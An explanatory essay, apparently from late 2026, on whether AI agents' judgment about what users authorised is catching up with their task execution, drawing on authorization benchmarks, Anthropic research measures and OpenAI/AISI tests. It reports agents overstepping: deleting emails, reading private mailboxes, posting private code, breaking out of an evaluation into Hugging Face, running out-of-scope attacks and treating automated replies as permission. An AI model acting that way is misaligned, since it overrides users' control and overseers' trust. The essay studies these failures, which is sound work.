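# Will AI judgment catch up with AI execution as training matures?

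## Execution, judgment and what a narrower gap would mean

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to pursue a goal by taking actions as well as writing text. It runs commands, searches the web, edits files or sends email, reads what comes back, and picks its next step. One complete attempt at a task is called a run. By late 2026 companies let agents work for hours before a person looked at the results, and agents did very well on tasks with a clear end point. They did less well at deciding what is worth doing, keeping to what the user permitted, and knowing when to stop or ask. People who expect more training to fix this and people who expect it to make things worse are often talking about different abilities, which differ partly because of how developers make agents.

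### How developers make an agent

Developers train AI models in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes in its opening chapter. The largest stage is pretraining. A developer collects an immense amount of text, and often images and audio, and runs it through a neural network. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's internal connections whenever the network predicts wrongly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that can continue almost any piece of text. The training data includes many accounts of failed projects and of employees who exceeded their authority, so in some sense the model has the relevant knowledge, but it has had no practice in acting on it.

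Next the developer uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked examples, such as the record of an expert using a search tool to answer a question. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, describes the drawback that the model copies runs it didn't produce, so it doesn't learn from the situations its own actions lead to.

Reinforcement learning (RL) fills that hole. The model attempts a task itself, the developer's system scores the attempt, and an algorithm makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. The score can come from people who say which of several answers they prefer, or from a program that checks whether a maths answer matches the known one or code passes its tests. The program's score is called a checkable reward, and it costs little, so a developer can apply it to millions of attempts.

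Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of the field, set out what changes when the model is an agent. In training on human preferences, the model receives one prompt, gives one response and gets one score. An agent acts over many steps, sees only part of its surroundings at each one, and changes those surroundings as it goes. Training then tries to maximise

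$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable connections, $s_t$ for the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action the agent takes there, and $T$ for the number of steps. $R$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many runs. The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. In the survey's formulation $R$ has one value when the agent completes the task, another for progress at a single step if the developer has defined any, and zero otherwise.

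If an agent reads a colleague's mailbox while doing a task and $R$ has no term for mailboxes, the reading counts the same as any neutral step because of the "zero otherwise". If the run succeeds, the algorithm makes its steps more likely, including the reading. Developers can add a term for this, and they also train models separately on values and on refusing harmful requests. The survey leaves that separate training outside its scope.

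The stages of training are becoming less distinct. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes mixing records of tool use into pretraining, including runs that the developer's own RL had generated, and reports that later RL was more stable and reached a higher level. *State2State* (2026), a paper on agent training, reviews methods for a stage in between, "mid-training", in which a model practises intermediate skills such as predicting how an environment will respond. It is hard to know how much of this the leading companies do because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, the public knows little about how developers build most of their advanced models.

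A trained model can't act in the world by itself. The developer adds scaffolding, which is software that connects the model to tools such as a browser, a memory store or a command line and feeds the results back in. At about the same point, the developer or the customer adds external safeguards (permissions, isolation, monitoring and approval steps), which the model has not learned. After release, the developer updates the system using signals from real use. An agent's good behaviour can therefore come from its training or from external safeguards, and someone who sees only the finished product can't easily tell which.

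### Execution and two kinds of judgment

Execution is carrying a given task through to its stated result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on how much of the company's research its Claude models now do, explains the idea with a career ladder. A new engineer hears that the export button is broken and fixes it. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goals.

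The top of that ladder requires judgment about the work, although lower levels involve it too. This judgment means choosing goals and next steps, deciding which results to trust, and dropping approaches that aren't working. Anthropic's list of what people still do better is nearly the same.

That list doesn't mention permission. Judgment about limits means recognising what the user authorised, which side effects are acceptable, and when to stop or ask. Any action outside what the user authorised is an overstep, even if it causes no harm. The companies do write about this ability elsewhere. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI expects an agent to use both kinds of judgment, filling in missing details itself while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding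 document for Claude, Anthropic weighs clear rules against good judgment as ways to guide a model, and names a lack of wisdom in turning good values into good actions as one source of unsafe behaviour.

It is often unclear whether an agent has overstepped, because users grant permission in ordinary language and leave most of it unsaid. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's authority into four parts: the data it may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the task, and how long it may continue. It bases the boundaries on professional norms as well as explicit rules. In its opening example, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the agent already has the contact record it needs but also searches private customer history and a manager's mailbox to make the draft richer. Some users would be pleased with the result, but Cao and colleagues count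 the searches as oversteps because the agent could have written the email without them. Anyone who thinks the request implied permission will count fewer oversteps, and no definition can fully settle that disagreement.

### Four test cases

Good judgment can directly improve execution. For example, a user asks an agent to make a program run faster, and the agent starts by rewriting the sorting code. After an hour it measures the program, finds that sorting accounts for 2% of the running time, and turns to the slow file reading instead. If the user had asked specifically for new sorting code, dropping the rewrite would still be sensible, but editing the file-reading code without telling the user might be an overstep, so the agent should report what it found and ask. If the whole task turns out to be impossible, an agent that stops and explains why has judged well but scores nothing on a test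 that rewards only completion.

An agent can complete a task and judge the work well but still fail by doing something the user didn't authorize. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example. Emily asks her agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her recommendations, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. The deleted messages were promotions, and she lost nothing of value. The paper still counts this as a failure because it damages Emily's trust and sense of control, and because in a professional setting she may have to answer for whatever her agent does. It adds that being able to delete a file does not give an agent permission to do so. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) draws a similar line, classifying an assistant that misunderstands its user and deletes files separately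 from one that understands the task but gets a medication dose wrong.

Knowing when to ask is part of judgment about limits, and an agent can fail at it by asking too much or too little. An agent might finish a task perfectly without overstepping, yet ask ten questions whose answers were all in the instruction, leaving the user to do half of the work she meant to hand over. A test that counts only oversteps would give this agent a perfect score. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that agents which consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often, but this is an association between runs and doesn't prove that making an agent ask more would help. Their simulated user also always answered the agent, while real users, as they concede, may be unavailable or grow tired of confirming things.

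An agent that never oversteps has not necessarily shown judgment, because it may be able to do hardly anything. Cao and colleagues, who call overstepping "drift", point out that a model that fails to act cannot drift. Of the 13 models they tested, the one that overstepped least finished the task in only about a quarter of the runs in which it stayed within bounds. A highly capable agent with every dangerous permission switched off would also never overstep, and that would not be evidence of judgment either.

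A tester can observe an agent's judgment about limits only if the forbidden action is possible and tempting and the agent also has a permitted way to finish. Both of these benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) meet these conditions. Each task in the drift benchmark has a permitted path that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut that breaks the rules. Zhang, Li and colleagues leave the forbidden action unblocked, and they let a run continue after the agent has completed its task because some agents might overstep only then.

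### What each kind of judgment costs the agent

Judgment about the work usually helps an agent finish the task. Judgment about limits often costs it something on the task.

An agent with better judgment about the work wastes fewer steps, relies on fewer false results and reaches the goal more often. Training that rewards reaching the goal will therefore tend to reward this kind of judgment, even if nobody planned it. An agent with better judgment about limits avoids a forbidden shortcut and takes the longer path, or stops and waits for an answer. The training formula above reduces its reward for the delay. If the shortcut takes 5 steps, the permitted path takes 30, both end in a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the shortcut earns $0.99^{4}$, or about 0.96, and the permitted path earns $0.99^{29}$, or about 0.75. Even without the discount, the permitted path would tend to earn less on average,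 because a 30-step path has more chances to go wrong and a run that goes wrong earns nothing.

There are exceptions on both sides. Restraint sometimes helps an agent complete its task, because a question to the user can reveal that the agent had misunderstood the goal, and deleting the wrong file can ruin the task. An agent that doubts its own result and says so, on the other hand, may lose a reward that a confident wrong answer would have earned from a careless test. How much restraint reduces task completion in practice is an empirical question, and the early measurements disagree. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, the models that completed more tasks also overstepped more, while Zhang, Li and colleagues found no correlation between the two. Still, because of the asymmetry, improvement in how agents choose experiments is little evidence that they will leave the manager's mailbox alone.

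### Four measures that can disagree

There are at least four ways to measure the gap. The error rate per decision divides an agent's bad decisions by all its decisions. It suits either kind of judgment, provided that someone can define a decision, which is harder than it sounds. Counting every keystroke as a decision, for example, would make any agent's error rate very low. The share of runs with an overstep counts a run as bad if the agent overstepped at least once. The shortfall of clean success is the number of runs that complete the task minus the number that complete it without any overstep. Total harm multiplies the number of runs by the rate of oversteps per run and by their average severity.

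An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Two models attempt the same 100 tasks. Model A completes 60, 10 of them with an overstep, and Model B completes 92, 50 of them with an overstep. Neither model oversteps in the runs it fails, and each run with an overstep contains exactly one bad decision. A makes 20 decisions per run and B makes 200. A's oversteps are deletions that cost $50 each to put right. B's are mostly cases of reading things it shouldn't, which cost $5 each.

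| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 100 | 60 | 92 |
| Completed with an overstep | 10 | 50 |
| Clean successes | 50 | 42 |
| Error rate per decision | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Share of runs with an overstep | 10% | 50% |
| Shortfall of clean success | 10 points | 50 points |
| Total harm over 1,000 runs | $5,000 | $2,500 |

B executes far better than A but has fewer clean successes, 42 against 50, so a customer who accepts only clean work should pick A. B's decisions are twice as good as A's on average, but its runs are five times as likely to contain an overstep because a long run includes many decisions, each with a small chance of error. B still does less total harm because each of its oversteps does little harm.

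The share of runs with an overstep and the shortfall match in this table only because neither model oversteps when it fails. If A also overstepped in 30 of its 40 failures, its share of runs with an overstep would rise from 10% to 40%, but its shortfall would stay at 10 points. This happens in practice, though at a lower rate. In a small fraction of the runs that Zhang, Li and colleagues recorded, the model exceeded the user's authority and did not complete the task.

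Cao and colleagues count clean successes directly because multiplying the completion rate by the share of runs within bounds is accurate only if oversteps are spread evenly across completed and failed runs. In this example, all the oversteps occur in completed runs, so multiplying gives too high a figure. B completes 92% of its tasks and stays within bounds in 50% of its runs, which would give 46% clean success, but the true figure is 42%. For A, the same method gives 54%, and the true figure is 50%. Cao and colleagues also report clean successes as a share of the runs without an overstep, which is 56% for A (50 of 90) and 84% for B (42 of 50). B can evidently do most of this work without overstepping, but it oversteps on half the tasks.

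Unlike the other three, total harm depends on how much people use the product. Suppose customers run B 20,000 times a month, causing $50,000 of harm. Its successor oversteps in 10% of runs instead of 50%, and customers come to rely on it and run it a million times a month. Monthly harm then rises tenfold, to $500,000.

Figures that Anthropic released in September 2026 about its internal agents have a similar shape. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that an automatic monitor blocked about one agent decision in 47,000, which sounds negligible. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* supplies the other factor, more than a billion decisions in August, and together they imply over 20,000 blocked decisions in a month. (A blocked decision is only a rough stand-in for an overstep, since any monitor stops some innocent actions and misses some bad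 ones.)

Severity is the least certain of these numbers. If only lost email counts, the severity of what happened in Emily's inbox is zero, and so is the total harm, even though the agent overstepped. If her loss of trust counts, severity is above zero, but it's hard to see how anyone would measure it.

A gap can also narrow for a bad reason, so a smaller shortfall is good news only when clean successes rise as well. If B were retrained so cautiously that it completed only 45 tasks, 5 of them with an overstep, its shortfall would drop from 50 points to 5, but its clean successes would also drop, from 42 to 40. The gap would nearly close by that measure, and the customer would be slightly worse off. Something similar happened when Cao and colleagues put models inside more elaborate scaffolding. Oversteps fell for three of the four models they tried, but the ability to finish within bounds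 fell sharply too.

### Why a speed-up and a percentage do not subtract

In AI research, the most discussed gap is between how well a model runs experiments and how well it chooses them. The two abilities are usually measured in different units, and Anthropic has published good examples of both measurements. To test execution, it gives each new Claude model the same task, which is to take some code that trains a small AI model and make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

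To test judgment, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see the rest of the session, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%. Anthropic cautions that it picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so the 64% doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than researchers in general. The figure is useful mainly for comparing one model with the next.

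Subtracting 64% from a 52-fold speed-up doesn't measure the gap between execution and judgment, because the two figures are on different scales. A speed-up is a ratio with no upper limit, while a share of good choices can't exceed 100%. In practice its limit is lower, since even an answer written with knowledge of how the session ended won't win every comparison. The baselines also differ, because the speed-up is measured against a fixed piece of code and the percentage against a researcher performing worse than usual.

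The size of the gap between execution and judgment, and whether it is widening, depend on how each is measured. If three successive models reached speed-ups of 50, 100 and 200 times and chose the better next step 64%, 70% and 76% of the time, a chart of raw speed-ups would show execution pulling away at an increasing rate. A chart of doublings would show both improving steadily, execution by one doubling per model and judgment by six percentage points. There is no way to convert doublings into percentage points, so one reader could report a widening gap and another a constant one without either being wrong.

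Other headline figures have the same problem. Mint reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share reflects both execution and whatever judgment the tasks needed, so a rise could come from improvement in either.

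Subtracting one number from another works when both describe the same runs in the same unit, as total success and clean success do. A tester could build a comparable measure of judgment about the work by giving an agent goals that an expert chose, then letting it choose its own, and scoring the value of the results on one scale. If the agent reached something worthwhile 80% of the time with the expert's goals and 30% of the time with its own, the gap would be 50 points, and testers could check whether a later model narrowed it. A demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026 covers only the case where people choose the goal. Claude agents designed every experiment themselves while working on an open problem in AI safety, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the demonstration did not test whether the agents would have picked a problem worth solving.

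## What the measurements show so far

Two benchmarks from late 2026 report total success and clean success for the same runs in the same unit, so readers can compare the two. These benchmarks are the most direct measures of judgment about limits, but each covers only one point in time. Finding out whether the gap is narrowing requires running the same test on successive models. Few people have done this, and most of them work for the company that made the models.

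### Tasks chosen because agents misbehaved on them

The Authorization Drift Benchmark, published by Cao and colleagues in November 2026, contains 648 tasks from seven areas of work, such as finance, security and office productivity. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted each scenario, and later stages turned the draft into a simulated workplace with working tools and invented records. The temptation to take forbidden steps comes from the results of permitted ones. An agent that looks up a customer, as it should, might get back a record with a remark that contains no instructions but makes a further, forbidden lookup seem natural.

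To pick the tasks, Cao and colleagues ran two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Llama-3.3-70B, four times each on every candidate. They kept a task only if the models completed all the required steps in at least one of the eight runs and gave in to a temptation in at least two. The benchmark therefore leaves out tasks on which agents behave well. Cao and colleagues warn that it is a stress test and that its rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

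They then tested 13 models, with between 4 billion and 397 billion parameters (the adjustable connections in the network), in 25,207 runs, some with more elaborate scaffolding. A program detected oversteps by comparing each tool call with a list of calls forbidden for that task. A separate language model judged whether the agent had done the job from a record with the forbidden steps removed, so the agent couldn't get credit for them.

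Seven of the models, tested without extra scaffolding, show the pattern:

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with an overstep | Clean successes | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% | 9.4 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% | 39.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.3% | 45.0% | 50.7% | 39.6 |
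| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% | 52.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% | 55.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed far more tasks than Llama-3.3-70B, an older and weaker model, but it overstepped so often that it had fewer clean successes. The small Ministral-3-14B had the most clean successes of all 13 models. Llama-4-Maverick rarely oversteps because it makes little progress on most tasks.

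Most of the tasks appear to have a permitted solution, so a lack of one probably doesn't fully explain why the strong models overstep. Cao and colleagues found that at least one of eight models succeeded cleanly on 86% of the tasks. Even if a clean success is impossible on the rest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved less than half of the clean successes possible. A manual review gave somewhat weaker evidence that the tasks can be finished cleanly: the reviewer checked 20 tasks and confirmed that the permitted path worked in 14.

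The oversteps also cluster by task and don't look like random slips. Over four attempts at each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped at least once on 66.2% of the tasks. If every attempt had carried the same independent 57.1% risk, that figure would have been about 97%. The model never overstepped on a third of the tasks, and on the others it overstepped in about 86% of its attempts. This suggests that the model applies a fairly consistent standard for what a request permits, which differs from the standard of the people who wrote the rules. Running the task again would rarely help.

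For every model, the most common overstep was reading data that the task didn't need, usually in the first half of the run. Cao and colleagues matched the forbidden calls to data-protection and cybersecurity laws in the EU, mainland China, Singapore and Hong Kong to show why this matters even when no files are lost. The most frequent match was the EU rule that organisations should use only the personal data they need. They add that a match doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

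Six models completed between 90% and 93% of the tasks, but their overstep rates ranged from 43.4% to 60.5%. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the largest of the six had the lowest rate and the smallest had the next lowest. Task selection may explain some of it. Llama-3.3-70B seldom oversteps, so Qwen3.6-35B-A3B probably produced most of the oversteps that qualified tasks for the benchmark. It was then tested on those same tasks and had the highest overstep rate of all 13 models.

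### Tasks based on real complaints

For AuthorizationBench, published in October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of real agent behavior from online forums, news reports, legal documents and research papers. They expanded these into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the kind of pressure on the agent. In one task, the user asks why some code won't compile and allows the agent to consult a forum. One of the tested agents posted the user's private code there from her account, then reported the correct fix.

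Four models attempted every task: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. Each ran once per task at low and at high reasoning effort (a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts) in each of three kinds of scaffolding, which made 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs. They completed about 92% of the tasks but only 75% cleanly, a gap of 17 to 18 points. A language model judged the runs. A person who labelled 100 of them without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on oversteps in 97 and on completion in all 100.

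Agents overstepped about as often when they thought more. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Across individual combinations of model and scaffolding, the change ranged from a fall of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.6, and none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This suggests that carelessness was not the cause, since more thinking ought to help if it were.

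At high effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash often kept exploring when it should have finished, and 22% of its runs hit the limit of 35 steps. In one task, the user wanted this quarter's target figure from a file in the agent's workspace. The agent listed the running processes, searched the home directory outside its workspace, read a private finance file there, and ran out of steps. It failed at both kinds of judgment, knowing when to stop and staying within the task. The first failure contributed to the second, because an agent that doesn't know when it's done has more steps in which to go beyond its task.

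Ordinary pressure also led agents to overstep more often than attacks did. Zhang, Li and colleagues made 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the pressure to overstep came from a malicious instruction planted in the agent's surroundings or from something harmless in the situation. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of the runs with a planted instruction and 23.5% of the runs with harmless pressure. In another 91 pairs, the rate was 17.9% for oversteps that would cause direct harm and 20.8% for those that wouldn't, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers guess that developers have trained agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to respect the boundaries of a request, which fits the first comparison better than the second.

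Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% when they didn't. The association remained after adjustment for model, scaffolding, reasoning effort and type of task. Agents asked in 31.8% of runs overall, from 8.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. Even if asking caused the whole difference, having every agent ask every time would only lower the overall rate from 19.2% to 14.0%. The simulated user never volunteered where the boundary was, so an agent could ask about one thing and overstep on another.

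Both benchmarks give the agent a permitted way to finish. *ScopeBench* (2026), a September pilot on security testing, also includes cases where the agent can't reach the goal without exceeding its authorization and should stop. Agents exceeded their authorization in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. The paper calls its results provisional and not a ranking of models, but the wide spread suggests that some models are much better at stopping than others.

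### Do more capable agents overstep more?

The two larger benchmarks seem to give conflicting results on whether overstepping rises with completion. It did in the drift benchmark, but not across the 24 combinations in AuthorizationBench. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort had the lowest overstep rate in AuthorizationBench, 10.5%, and Sol completed about 95% of the tasks.

Much of the disagreement comes from which models each paper tested. In the drift benchmark, completion ranges from 27% to 93%, and the weakest models contribute much of the trend of overstepping rising with completion, since an agent that can barely operate its tools has few chances to misuse them. In AuthorizationBench, three of the four models complete about 95% of tasks and the fourth completes 83%, so completion varies too little to show much of a trend. The six strongest models in the drift benchmark also have similar completion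 rates, yet their overstep rates differ by 17 points. Both sets of results fit the explanation that a model needs a certain competence before it can overstep much, and that beyond that point its overstep rate depends on other things, such as how its developer trained it. This is only a guess, because neither paper varied the training.

The tests also differ. The drift benchmark kept only tasks where the bait had worked, while AuthorizationBench built its tasks from documented cases. That difference alone could account for rates around 50% on the first and 20% on the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57.1% of runs on the drift benchmark, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, overstepped in 16% to 25% of runs in the paired comparisons on AuthorizationBench. These results don't establish a sharp improvement from one Sonnet to the next, because no model was run on both tests.

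Neither benchmark measures change over time. AuthorizationBench has one model from each of four developers and no older versions, so it can't show a trend. The drift benchmark comes closer because it includes two generations of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open models. The three Qwen3.5 models overstepped in 43% to 47% of runs, and the two newer Qwen3.6 models in 55% and 61%, with nearly the same completion rates. This could mean that the gap between execution and judgment widened from one generation to the next, but the models also differ in size and design, and one of the newer two helped select the tasks. Cao and colleagues say that comparisons within a family don't isolate a cause.

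Both benchmarks probably undercount oversteps, since each tests only for the kinds its designers thought of. Cao and colleagues note that this matters most for highly capable models, which may find forbidden routes that nobody listed. AuthorizationBench also limits each task to five minutes, and a longer job would give an agent more chances to overstep.

### Choosing the next step in research

Anthropic measured judgment about the work by running its next-step comparison on nine versions of Claude. The figure rose from 51% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. With only 129 moments in the comparison, chance alone could move each figure eight or nine points either way. The 13-point rise is probably real, since other evidence from Anthropic points the same way, but its size is uncertain.

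The judge, another Claude model, might prefer answers that resemble its own. Anthropic checked for this with 127 other moments, in which the researcher's next move had been strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it doesn't automatically side with the AI. The best model usually had a better idea when a researcher had gone wrong, but the models seldom improved on a good move.

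How often a model would beat a researcher in ordinary work depends on how often researchers go wrong. Suppose that a share $w$ of all research decisions are like the first set and the rest are like the second. The model's share of wins is then roughly

$$0.64\,w+0.20\,(1-w)$$

which reaches one half only when $w$ is about 0.68. Researchers would have to be making a poor choice two times out of three before the model's suggestions were better on average. The calculation is crude, because real decisions don't fall into two neat groups and the 20% isn't specific to Mythos Preview. It does explain how Anthropic can report a model that wins 64% of comparisons and still say that people have the better judgment.

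Anthropic's second measure is how often Claude Code, its programming agent, succeeds at the most open-ended tasks that staff give it in ordinary use, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. The success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. In one example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the debugging option responsible. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the work would normally take two to three days.

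Finding that option required judgment as well as execution, because most of the work was in deciding what to test next. A rise of this size is therefore good evidence that AI judgment is improving on decisions made during a task, after someone else has decided that the problem matters, but weaker evidence about anything beyond that. A Claude model counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction, so an overstep that nobody noticed would still count as a success. The mix of tasks also changes from month to month as staff learn what to hand over, and Anthropic warns that this can move the figures in the short term.

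The speed-up test measures almost only execution, because Anthropic fixes the goal and the score beforehand. The speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in eleven months, or roughly four doublings. Anthropic cautions against relying much on the multiple itself, since it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison between models is more reliable, because they all started from the same code. The next-step comparison covers the same months, since it includes models older than Opus 4, but the two tests use different units, so they can't show whether execution improved faster than judgment.

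Anthropic's demonstration on an open problem in AI safety falls somewhere in between. The problem was whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and the researchers scored progress as a share of the distance between a known floor and ceiling. Two researchers covered about 23% of that distance in a week. Claude agents covered 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents needed judgment to choose experiments, but they could see from a score after each one whether they were making progress. Their result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. A good researcher also tries to judge whether a method will work outside the test, and the score did not reward the agents for that.

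### Two years of reliability scores

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues examined whether agents became more dependable as they became more accurate, a question close to that of the gap between judgment and execution. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the longest period covered by any study here. The paper first appeared in February 2026, and the version published at a machine-learning conference later that year includes more recent models.

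The agents took two tests. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 τ-bench tasks whose answer keys other researchers had verified. They ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

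From all this they computed twelve scores in four groups. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with small changes. Predictability is whether its confidence matches its results, and safety covers how often it breaks rules and how badly. The formula for consistency of outcomes shows how they separated reliability from accuracy. If a share $p$ of the five runs on a task succeeded, the task scores

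$$(2p-1)^2$$

and the agent's consistency is the average of these scores over all the tasks. A task that the agent always completes scores 1, and so does a task that it always fails. A task that it completes four times out of five scores $(1.6-1)^2=0.36$. If an agent went from completing every task one time in five to completing every task four times in five, its accuracy would quadruple and its consistency would stay at 0.36.

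Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose a great deal, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Most models already scored close to the maximum on two of the three parts of robustness, which limits how much the average can rise even if other things improve. Consistency must also catch up eventually, since an agent that completes every task every time has a consistency score of 1. So the small gain in the average is weaker evidence than it looks, and the separate scores are more useful.

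Some of those did improve. Calibration, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, got noticeably better in recent models. Discrimination, which is whether the agent is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. For judgment, discrimination matters more. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks and always claims to be 80% sure is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives the user no idea which fifth of the work to check. An agent like that can't tell when to stop and ask, however honest it is about its average. (Rabanser and colleagues prompted the agents for these ratings, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would raise a doubt unasked.)

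The safety results include the only two-year trend for anything like judgment about limits, and it is encouraging. On τ-bench, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. The rules cover unauthorised changes, identity checks, attempts to talk the agent out of company policy, and correct amounts in refunds and charges. The most common violation was a wrong amount, which is an execution error, so a model that got better at arithmetic would look safer without learning anything about permission. The rules also come from a fixed list for 26 tasks, whereas much of the overstepping in the two authorization benchmarks involved permission that a user had not stated.

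Rabanser and colleagues suggest that calibration and safety improved because developers optimised for them, while consistency and discrimination lagged. Their study can't confirm this because it examines finished models from outside. If they're right, the gap between judgment and execution closes only where developers work to close it.

### One pair of models, opposite results

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it ran a new test on both Astra and older models. The test follows an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal security evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, and that Astra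 never did.

OpenAI also ran both models on more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on its staff's use of Codex, its programming agent. It reported that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. In browsing and office tests, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. On these figures, judgment about limits improved greatly in one generation, but the total number of serious flags would still rise if use more than doubled.

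The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported the same month that in its simulations Astra took unrequested, out-of-scope actions more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the most serious kind of these actions in 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol.

Part of this rise may be due to greater skill, because the 29.2% counts only completed attacks, not failed attempts. Astra is far better than Sol at this sort of work. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a later AISI test on a well-defended simulated company network, Astra succeeded in every run it completed and Sol in none. Astra would therefore complete more attacks even if both models were equally willing to overstep. But skill can't be the whole explanation,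 because AISI found that Astra also took more of the lesser unsanctioned actions.

The two testers also differed in how much their tests had in common with earlier failures. OpenAI designed its scope test around a known incident and changed Astra's training in the same period, so Astra may have learned to avoid that specific kind of failure. AISI says that past incidents are valuable for testing, but that testers also need to find failures that haven't happened before, and that nobody yet knows how to do this well. Both organisations caution that their results are limited because a model may behave differently when it notices that it's being tested. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block this activity, which is right for measuring what the model has learned but means that its rates don't apply to the finished product.

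Sol's results vary widely by test. It overstepped in 48% of OpenAI's cases and completed an out-of-scope attack in 6.3% of AISI's runs. On AuthorizationBench, which doesn't test specifically for attacks, its rate was between about 13% and 19%, depending on the scaffolding. These tests count different things, so none of these figures is Sol's true rate of overstepping, and comparing two models means little unless both took the same test.

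In AISI's runs, Astra often asked for permission before it acted and Sol never did, a difference the percentages don't capture. Astra got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment. According to Help Net Security, it sometimes treated this as approval, even in runs where its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured whether an agent asked before finishing, and by that measure Astra would look like the better-behaved model. But their simulated user always gave a proper answer, and refused when it should have, so their benchmark couldn't show what an agent does with a reply that neither grants nor refuses permission.

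## What happens as reinforcement learning takes more of the compute

Rabanser and colleagues suspected that agents had improved where developers tried to improve them and lagged elsewhere. If they are right, developers' choice of rewards matters more as reinforcement learning (RL) takes up more of a model's training. RL has grown fast since late 2024.

### How large RL's share has become

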